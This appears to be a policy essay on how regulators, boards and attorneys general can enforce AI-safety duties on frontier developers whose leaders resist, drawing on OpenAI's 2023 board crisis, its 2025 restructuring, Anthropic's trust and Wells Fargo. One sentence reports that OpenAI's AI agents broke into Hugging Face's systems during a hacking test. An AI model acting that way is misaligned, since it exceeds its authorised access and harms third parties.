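# Enforcing public-interest duties on an AI developer whose leadership may resist them

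## What changes when a firm's leaders may not want to comply

Governments place duties on companies whose work can hurt people who never chose to deal with them. Banks must hold enough capital to survive losses, nuclear operators must keep their reactors in repair, and car makers must keep exhaust fumes below a legal limit. In the mid-2020s legislators began to place similar duties on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The duties vary, but common ones are to test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. A regulator or a court then has to make sure that the company complies.

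Hardly any regulator can watch a company closely enough to enforce its duties without the company's help. Regulators therefore ask firms to report truthfully and correct their own faults, and use their few inspectors to cover the gaps. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes how British officials policed catch quotas in sea fishing. Boats moved about and landed fish at many points along the coast, and officials had the budget to inspect only a very small share of them. The quota system therefore relied on skippers to declare their catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and nobody could determine how many offences went undetected.

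The head of a company can hide more than a skipper who lies about one boat's catch, because the head decides what the whole company reports and whether anyone inside it fixes a fault. In an ordinary failure, a department falls behind, the leaders find out, and they fix the problem because they would rather comply. If the leaders are the source of the risk, the people who sign the report have a reason to falsify it, and nobody above them in the company can order a correction.

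### Three kinds of leader

How and why leaders resist affects what a regulator can do about it. Some take risks for profit. They will skip a month of safety tests to beat a rival to market, and will stop once skipping tests costs more than it earns. Others conceal what the firm is doing, perhaps for money or because they fear losing their posts, so the regulator receives false reports and its inspectors see only what the leaders have arranged for them to see. Financial incentives work poorly on a third group, who seek power that the law would deny them. These leaders may want to stay in charge after a lawful removal, escape oversight altogether or, in a possibility specific to AI, command systems loyal to one person.

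The same person can have motives both to comply and to resist. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which draws on years of fieldwork with inspectors, describes a nursing home administrator who cried when an inspection team gave her adverse findings. Braithwaite, a criminologist, later spent three days watching her at work. He saw a woman who cared about her residents and paid attention to the finances, but who also enjoyed control and resented any questioning of her orders. The inspectors appealed to her concern for residents while staying alert for an angry outburst. A regulator usually starts out in the same position, not knowing which motive will prevail.

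### The tools and the order of their use

Regulators' powers differ by country and industry, but most belong to a short list.

- Information: the firm must file reports and answer questions.
- Inspection: under an inspection right, officials can demand documents, enter premises, question staff or test a product.
- Licence conditions: the firm must keep meeting certain requirements in order to operate, grow or sell. One of them may be a fitness test, in which the regulator judges whether the firm or its managers are honest and competent enough to hold a licence or a post.
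- Fines.
- Orders: an injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A firm can also accept a binding list of dos and don'ts without a trial, which lawyers call a consent order.
- Action against individuals: this runs from prosecution to a prohibition order, which bars a named person from working in the industry.
- Closure: the regulator suspends the licence or takes it away for good.

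Scholars and officials disagreed for decades about how soon a regulator should turn to harsher sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite answered with the enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it permanently. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that happens there, so persuasion is routine and revocation is rare. When the firm reforms, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

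The rule for climbing comes from game theory. John Scholz, a political scientist, had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other's cooperation, although both do better by cooperating than by fighting. A good strategy over many rounds is tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, retaliating at once, and forgiving as soon as it cooperates again. Against a firm that always cheats, a regulator using tit for tat is exploited only in the first round.

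The middle layers matter because an agency whose only real weapon is to take a television station off the air will almost never dare to use it, and the station's owners know that. Gradual escalation also makes stalling unprofitable, since a firm that holds out for a cheaper deal faces rising penalties and more frequent visits. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that, paradoxically, the harsher the sanction at the top, the more cases the regulator can settle by talking at the bottom. They had some evidence from a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers. But the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others, so in 1992 the central claim was still a conjecture.

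The case for a soft start draws heavily on *Going by the Book* (1982), by the political scientists Bardach and Kagan. They interviewed American officials and the businesses they regulated, and concluded that flexible enforcement succeeds where legalistic enforcement produces unreasonable demands. They object that adversarial enforcement destroys cooperation. Managers who feel that inspectors treat them as crooks stop volunteering anything, and whole industries develop a "subculture of resistance", in which firms teach one another how to fight the agency in court. The term comes from Ayres and Braithwaite, who accept the point. Their example of an agency that antagonized firms without deterring them was the American workplace safety agency of the time, which imposed small fines in most encounters and had no serious threat behind them.

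This objection has force if most managers start out willing to comply and turn hostile because of how officials treat them. Believers in deterrence assume the opposite, that managers are like Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who looks at the law only to see what he can get away with. Ayres and Braithwaite assume a mixture, and think the regulator can find out which sort of manager it has from how the manager responds. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (Braithwaite 2005) later matched each part of the pyramid to a type of person: dialogue for the virtuous, deterrence for the rational calculator, and incapacitation (taking away the job or the licence) for the incompetent or irrational.

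A profit-seeking leader fits this scheme well, but the other two types do not. A regulator climbs the pyramid in response to violations it has seen, so a leader who conceals them successfully can keep the regulator's good will and stay at the bottom for years. Baldwin and Black make a related complaint that theories of this type cover responding to non-compliance in much more depth than detecting it. A power-seeking leader may be competent and rational and still not respond to a fine. The regulator should start at the top of the pyramid with such a leader, because a gradual climb gives them time to act. Baldwin and Black argue more generally that a regulator should skip the lower layers when it already knows that a group of firms is ill-disposed to advice.

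Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, reckoned that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one official's impressions of an economy with many thousands of firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator cannot rely much on the average, because one bad leader may control a large part of the industry.

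Inspectors still have reason to be civil when a firm's leaders are hostile, because its employees may be willing to help. Ayres and Braithwaite report that coal mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff gave inspectors a useful tip at almost every inspection. Inspectors who behaved like police heard much less. Friendly inspectors can therefore gather the evidence an agency needs to deal severely with a firm's leaders, provided employees believe the agency will act on what they tell it.

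### Regulatory capture

Friendly relations between a regulator and a firm can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates or the interests of their owners. Bribery can cause capture, but so can ordinary working relations. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that cooperation and capture develop under the same conditions, when officials have wide discretion and deal with the same firms year after year. The standard remedies are to rotate staff, narrow their discretion or give one agency several industries to cover, but each makes cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose bringing in public-interest groups as a third party with the power to watch the regulator.

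A firm's leaders can make a regulator more lenient without corrupting anyone. *Squawking & Capture*, the Cicero Institute think tank's account of work on bureaucracies, describes a firm that complains loudly about every tough decision and stays quiet about generous ones. Officials who care about their reputations become more generous in response, especially those least sure of their own information. This seems especially dangerous when the company understands the technology far better than the agency does.

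Some scholars think people use the word "capture" too freely. Lawrence Baxter, writing on bank regulation, argues that it is often proper for banks to work closely with government, even if the relationship looks improper. That seems right, though incomplete, since an agency that keeps its distance from a technical industry learns little about it. A better sign of capture is that officials have the evidence and the power to act against a firm and keep finding reasons not to.

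### When a fine deters, and when it cannot

The middle of the pyramid rests on penalties, and there is a simple condition for a penalty to work on a calculating firm. Let G be what the firm gains by breaking the rule, F the fine, and p the probability that the regulator detects the violation and makes the fine stick. A firm that cares only about its average result will obey if

p × F > G.

Suppose a company can earn an extra $40 million by releasing a model early, without a test that the law requires. The regulator catches one such violation in ten, and the fine is $100 million. The expected penalty is only $10 million, so the company skips the test. The regulator could deter this by raising the fine above $400 million, if the statute permits (the EU's AI Act, like most laws, sets a ceiling). Alternatively, if it caught half of all violations, the same $100 million fine would carry an expected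 penalty of $50 million, and skipping the test would no longer be profitable. Leaders who conceal violations reduce the expected penalty by making detection less likely.

Employees can raise the chance that a violation is caught more cheaply than inspectors can. Braithwaite recommends laws that let a whistleblower, usually someone senior enough to know what is going on, bring the case personally and keep 25 per cent of the penalty.

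But better detection is sometimes not enough, for example when the firm cannot pay. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes this from the case of the wrongdoer who never comes to court, which is useful because the remedies differ. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave the classic analysis. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. If the company in the example owned only $300 million, a billion-dollar fine would take at most $300 million. At one chance in ten, that is an expected loss of $30 million against a gain of $40 million, so no fine of any size would deter it.

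The same limit weakens the incentive to be careful. In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, q(x), falls as x rises. The best x for society minimises x + q(x)L, where L is the loss from an accident. A risk-neutral firm that is liable for any accident it causes, but has assets A smaller than L, minimises x + q(x)A instead. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. If the loss were $5 billion, a $2 million safety measure that cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point would save the public $50 million on average. It would save the utility's owners only $1 million, so they would not buy it.

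Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing. This gives the firm a stronger reason to take care, but only if a court can later establish what it did. A firm with $30,000 may well choose not to buy $100,000 of insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to bear. The law can require firms to insure. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful the firm is, but weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot. Insurers may be unable to observe this when a firm's leader deceives inspectors, because that leader will probably deceive insurers too.

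Even a rich company can be hard to deter, because shareholders pay the fine and they may not be the people who broke the rule. Suppose the chief executive owns 2 per cent of the company and stands to gain $5 million personally, in bonus and reputation, from the early release. The $100 million fine that was large enough to deter the company in the earlier example would cost the executive $2 million, or an expected $1 million at even odds of detection. Shareholders could in principle sack an executive who does this, if they learn of it in time and have the votes.

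Regulators have sometimes targeted individual managers. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how the US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the wrongdoing and on which senior managers the firm should dismiss or demote. A similar modern practice is to appoint a corporate monitor, an outsider who works inside a firm after wrongdoing to check that it keeps its promises to the authorities. Publicity can also hurt. In interviews after corporate scandals, executives cared deeply about their reputations even where profits had barely suffered.

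Some harms cannot be undone. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) studies accidents in which the victim receives only partial compensation, for example because of serious injury or death. The threat of a fine may still make a firm take care, but if it doesn't, collecting the fine won't repair the harm. Tit for tat loses only the first round against a determined cheat, but that round could be a catastrophe. Baldwin and Black report a standing criticism of the pyramid, that when the risk is catastrophic, the right response may be to go straight to the upper layers.

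Braithwaite partly disagrees. He would begin with dialogue even when a nuclear operator flouts safety rules and puts thousands of lives at risk, because people accept coercion more readily after dialogue has failed. But he calls this a presumption that a regulator may override for compelling reasons. Good evidence that the operator's leaders are lying would surely be one.

The condition fails most completely for a leader who seeks power. Both p and F depend on a court or agency that can enforce its decisions, and the leader may be trying to escape that authority. A penalty that takes effect after the leader has succeeded is no deterrent. The regulator has to detect the attempt and act while the leader still needs its approval, for example for a licence or a product release.

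## OpenAI's board and the limits of internal governance

A company's own board can usually act against a dangerous leader sooner than a regulator can, because directors can dismiss a chief executive without a court's permission or proof that anyone broke a law. OpenAI's directors had unusual freedom to do this. The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, and the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity.

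### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as chairman and resigned the same day.

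Toner gave examples in an interview six months later, alleging that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The new board replied that an outside law firm's review had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Altman's candour came up again in 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, described Altman as telling one person one thing and another the opposite. Altman said he had not seen her testimony. If Toner is right, the directors had the same difficulty as a regulator facing a leader who conceals information, because they depended on Altman for the facts they needed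 to supervise him.

The board reversed itself within five days. Investors spent the weekend pressing it to reinstate Altman, but the board appointed a new interim chief executive instead. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

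Hardly anyone disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the board lost because most of what made OpenAI valuable could leave with him. A frontier developer depends on people who know how to train the next model, and California courts will not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft had computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and it could offer the employees jobs. Employees also stood to lose money if Altman did not return, because investors were about to buy their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion and that sale would probably have collapsed without him. As more employees signed the letter threatening to leave, signing became safer for the others. The directors still controlled the company on Monday evening, but almost all of its employees might have left by the end of the week.

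Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Her argument was reasonable, since the directors had no duty to keep the firm valuable. But most of the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose directors had no comparable duty to humanity. A board can only restrain its own company. If a regulator had licensed the whole industry, Microsoft would have needed a licence too, and moving there would have done much less to escape restraint.

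One could instead blame the directors' tactics. They explained almost nothing to the staff and warned Microsoft only minutes before the announcement. More employees might have stayed on the board's side if it had had a detailed account of Altman's conduct ready that Friday. We cannot tell from one case how much difference that would have made, though the employees would still have had the same money at stake.

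### The restructuring of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could stop it. American law has state attorneys general protect charities because the people a charity exists to help usually cannot sue for themselves. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings and Bonta pressed OpenAI to drop the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised one.

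Under the revised plan the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains Bonta's conditions, of which these matter most:

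- Safety decisions: on safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all.
- Releases: the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Separate directors: the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
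- Notice: the Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move of headquarters out of California.
- Information: senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations.

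Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no fines. If OpenAI broke a term, the attorney general would presumably ask the court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. He also keeps his ordinary powers over charities, which include investigating them, demanding their records and suing directors who misuse charitable assets.

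Terms with a yes-or-no answer are the easiest to enforce. A judge can tell from two lists of names whether a director sits on both boards. The duty to consider only the mission is much harder to enforce, because a board can nearly always describe a profitable decision as good for humanity. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reported that Brockman made a similar argument in a memo to staff in late 2026. He named revenue as the company's most important business metric and argued that it pays for the research that makes AI cheaper for everyone. He may well be right, but a court would struggle to decide whether a director who approved an early release was thinking of the mission or of the revenue.

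Notice is useful because it gives the attorney general time to reach a court before a deal closes. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* compares OpenAI's structure with that of the Hershey Company, which a charitable trust controls. When the trust tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained an injunction, and the trust abandoned the sale.

OpenAI does not have to notify the attorney general before it trains or releases a model, even a dangerous one, and the California Attorney General obtained no right to test models. The Foundation's board can also end the structure by giving up its special shares, presumably after giving notice. Bonta made his consent depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so a material omission would free him to object again. But by then, the share structure of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would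 be very difficult to unwind.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

### The first year under the agreement

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. For most of the first year the only exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed a second, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once led the company's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics one year after the deal, describes this as the bare minimum, since it left nine of the 11 directors on both boards. These nine must put the mission first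 as Foundation directors, but when they act as directors of the corporation, they must also consider investors' returns in any decision that isn't about safety and security.

The same critics allege self-dealing. They point to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras.

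Separate directors would not remove every conflict of interest. The Foundation's wealth consists mainly of its stake in the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, puts that wealth at $167 billion. If halting a model cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would have about $8 billion less for curing diseases and its other causes, so even a director who owned no shares might hesitate to halt it.

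Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed other releases. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

The coalition's review is otherwise critical. It found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time, although the Foundation had hired several people to give money away. OpenAI had also not revised its main safety policy since April 2025, despite committing to review it at least once a year. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On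 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. California's attorney general has since investigated the incident.

In its own account of the year, OpenAI stresses what it gave up for safety. In a November 2026 essay, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarised, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They added that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In his memo on revenue, Brockman also told staff to resist commercial pressures that interfere with the mission.

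Both accounts could be accurate. The committee delayed releases and the company paused its training, so OpenAI did not always put profit first. But Kolter reported no resistance, so nobody yet knows what would happen if the committee ordered a halt and Altman refused. The two boards would then have to choose between the committee and Altman, and the employees who forced Altman's return in 2023 might try to influence the decision.

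### Who can sue

The attorneys general have leverage over OpenAI only because a charity sits above the business. A public benefit corporation without a charity above it answers mainly to its shareholders. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders who hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, alone or as a group, may sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. In a listed company, a holding worth $2 million is also enough. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, at which 2 per cent would cost about $17 billion. Members of the public cannot sue, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of the public purpose.

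Shareholders who qualify seldom have a reason to demand less profit. Even when they do, the standard is very forgiving to directors. A director meets it by making an informed decision, free of personal conflicts, that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved.

Directors can also be liable for failing to supervise the company, but only in extreme cases. Under the rule a Delaware court set in the 1996 Caremark case, shareholders must show that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or had such a system and consciously ignored its reports. Carelessness is not enough. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit of this kind go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for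 discussing the subject. A board that sets up a safety committee and keeps minutes therefore greatly reduces its members' risk of liability, even if the committee never stops anything. If the shareholders win, the damages usually go to the company, since they sue on its behalf.

These duties become stronger when outside law is specific. Delaware courts consider it disloyal for directors to knowingly let their company break the law, even if breaking it is profitable. If a statute requires a certain safety test, directors who deliberately skip it face a much greater risk of liability than directors who strike a poor balance between profit and humanity's interests.

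Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have clarified who can enforce a charitable mission, but it was decided on timing. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep it a charity and enriched themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors never reached the merits (Gulf News, *Statute of limitations*, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or what a donor can demand from a charity that does. Musk said he would appeal.

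Donors are generally in a weak position to sue. California's statute for its own charities allows suits by directors, officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general, who can also authorise someone else to sue. A donor without such an interest does not qualify. The jury also held Musk to a three-year limit, while California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Judges may be reluctant to let a private plaintiff undo what public officials have negotiated, and Engadget saw some of that reluctance in Musk's case. Enforcing OpenAI's mission therefore depends in practice on two elected officials, and on how much attention and money they can spare for it.

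### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is a public benefit corporation with no charity above it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that earns no money but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. On paper, Anthropic's directors have a weaker safety duty than OpenAI's, since they must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose. But the trustees who choose most of them are more independent of management than the nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards.

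The trust did not always have a working majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists the seven board seats as they stood in early October 2026. The trust was entitled to fill four of them but had left one vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

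The share offering added founder control through a single share, held jointly by Anthropic's seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with founder control at other technology companies. Zuckerberg alone has a majority of the votes at Meta, whereas no single founder controls Anthropic's joint share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who is still with the company gets one vote on how to use it.

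Founder control protects a company's mission from outside investors, because shareholders who want faster releases cannot outvote the founders or sell the company to someone more compliant. But if the founders themselves threaten the mission, only the trust can restrain them, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. It would have to replace directors first and rely on the new ones to dismiss him.

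Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent. The company presents this as a safeguard, and it is one if the trustees prove foolish or corrupt. But in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and the staff loyal to him defeated its board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar coalition at Anthropic could defeat the trust without making that threat.

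### The case for relying on boards

Despite this record, internal governance can do things that a regulator cannot. In November 2023 no American agency licensed frontier developers, and no statute required Altman to be candid with anyone outside the company. The board was the only body that could remove him for a lack of candour, and it did so in a day. A regulator with the same suspicions would have needed legal grounds, evidence and probably months of hearings.

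Boards can also know much more than public officials. Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and receives everything that its directors receive, while the attorney general's office has a quarterly meeting. OpenAI's committee can also act on judgment alone, so it may stop a model that has passed every test. An official who tried this would have to show a court which rule the company had broken. Somebody needs that discretion, because technology that changes every few months will often present dangers that legislators have not anticipated.

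These advantages exist when the leaders are willing to be restrained, or when the board can hold out against them. A regulator could help the board hold out. If a licence had depended on a fitness test in 2023, and dismissal for dishonesty had been a reason to fail it, Microsoft would have had to think harder before hiring Altman to run a laboratory, and employees would have had less to gain by following him.

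Government can also push the other way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use. By its account, chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, after he admitted to an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department said that it had reached no conclusion about her. On 17 November the board announced that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him six days later, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed directors to do so.

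Much of what happened around Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia resembled OpenAI in 2023. The company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after he resigned, and employees and investors signed a petition for his return. The shares rose by more than 31 per cent on the day he came back. The board said it was satisfied with his candour and that his return posed no risk to national security. It kept its investigation open and set up a committee on export controls, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. The directors might have made the same decision based on the share price alone.

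Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. He also owned Nvidia shares, which drew lawmakers' attention. His administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and at the time it was investigating whether one of Nvidia's customers had broken those rules. Nvidia's directors could hardly ignore a request from the government that regulates them. An agency whose head answers to the president would have found it just as hard to insist that Huang stay away.

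## Wells Fargo and the supervision of banks

Bank regulators have some of the powers that OpenAI's directors had over Altman, and a few the directors lacked. Regulators can question managers at any time, order a bank to change before it has broken any law, and bar its chief executive from the industry. American agencies have had most of these powers since the 1960s, so there is a long record of how the powers work on leaders who resist.

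### How supervision differs from law enforcement

Bank supervisors can examine a bank without suspecting an offence, whereas police and prosecutors usually begin with a suspected offence and then have to prove in open court that a particular person committed it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones all year round. The examiners can read a bank's records and question its employees, and anyone who knowingly deceives them about something important commits a crime.

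Examiners handle most of their findings privately. They rate the bank and send its managers a list of faults to correct, known as "matters requiring attention". The bank is not allowed to publish either. Secrecy encourages bankers to be frank and prevents a bad rating from starting a run on the bank. But outsiders cannot tell how strict the supervisors are being, so rumours spread. In *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, Levitt (2025) describes an analyst asking Citigroup's chief executive in October 2024 whether regulators had secretly limited her bank's growth. She gave a vague answer, and the bank's shares had fallen 5 per cent by the time she issued a clear denial.

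If private pressure fails, the agency can issue a public cease-and-desist order. It must show either a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice", which courts have generally taken to mean imprudent conduct that exposes the bank to abnormal risk. It does not have to show that anyone committed a crime or that the bank lost money. Most banks sign a consent order. If a bank refuses, an administrative law judge within the executive branch holds a hearing and recommends a decision to the head of the agency. The agency only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The bank can appeal the final decision to a federal court.

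This sequence resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that the officials are already inside the firm when they begin to escalate, which should make concealment much harder.

### What the examiners knew

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, ran a campaign called "Going for Gr-Eight" to sell each household an average of eight products. Branch employees who missed their sales targets risked losing their jobs. Many met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not requested, and moved customers' money into them to make them look genuine. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* reports the bank's estimate that customers may not have authorised about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications. Lawyers for former executives have criticised the methods behind such estimates. Nobody disputes that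 the bank fired 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years.

Examiners had evidence of the problem by January 2010. According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were cheating the bonus scheme. She replied that the bank received so many complaints because its culture encouraged people to make them, and that it investigated them. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had looked for the root cause. Later examinations checked whether the bank had a procedure for handling complaints but did not test whether the complaints were true.

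The *Los Angeles Times* published articles about the practices in October and December 2013. In January 2014 the OCC told the bank that an examination had found nothing in the bonus scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. The OCC had relied on a high-level review, partly because it was short of examiners. Serious scrutiny came only in 2015, when the city of Los Angeles sued the bank.

By then, as Wells Fargo admitted in a 2020 agreement with prosecutors, leaders of its branch network were misleading the OCC with information that understated both the pressure to sell and the scale of the misconduct. But nobody had hidden the 700 complaints from the examiners in 2010. The Treasury inspector general's audit, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), reports that the examiners said they had limited resources and other priorities, and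 that the bank's good reputation gave them confidence in what its managers told them. A right to inspect is of little use if inspectors accept managers' explanations of the evidence the inspectors already have.

In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to Los Angeles. It also had to refund customers' fees, which the bureau expected to total at least $2.5 million. The penalties totaled $185 million, or about three days' earnings for a bank that had earned about $23 billion the year before.

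The public reaction was far more damaging. John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned a month later after a hostile hearing in Congress, and further scandals became public over the following year.

### The Federal Reserve's cap on growth

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the company that owns the bank, tried something it had never done before. It prohibited Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the company improved its governance. Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) set out the steps:

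- Within 60 days, the company had to submit two plans, one to make its board more effective and the other to improve its control of compliance and operational risks.
- The Federal Reserve had to accept both plans, and the company had to adopt and carry them out.
- Outside experts acceptable to the regulator then had to review the results.
- The cap would end only when the Federal Reserve confirmed in writing that the company had met every condition.

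Compliance with the cap itself was easy to check. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve compared the company's average assets over the latest two quarters with the total for the end of 2017. The company could choose which businesses to expand and which to shrink, as long as the total stayed below the limit.

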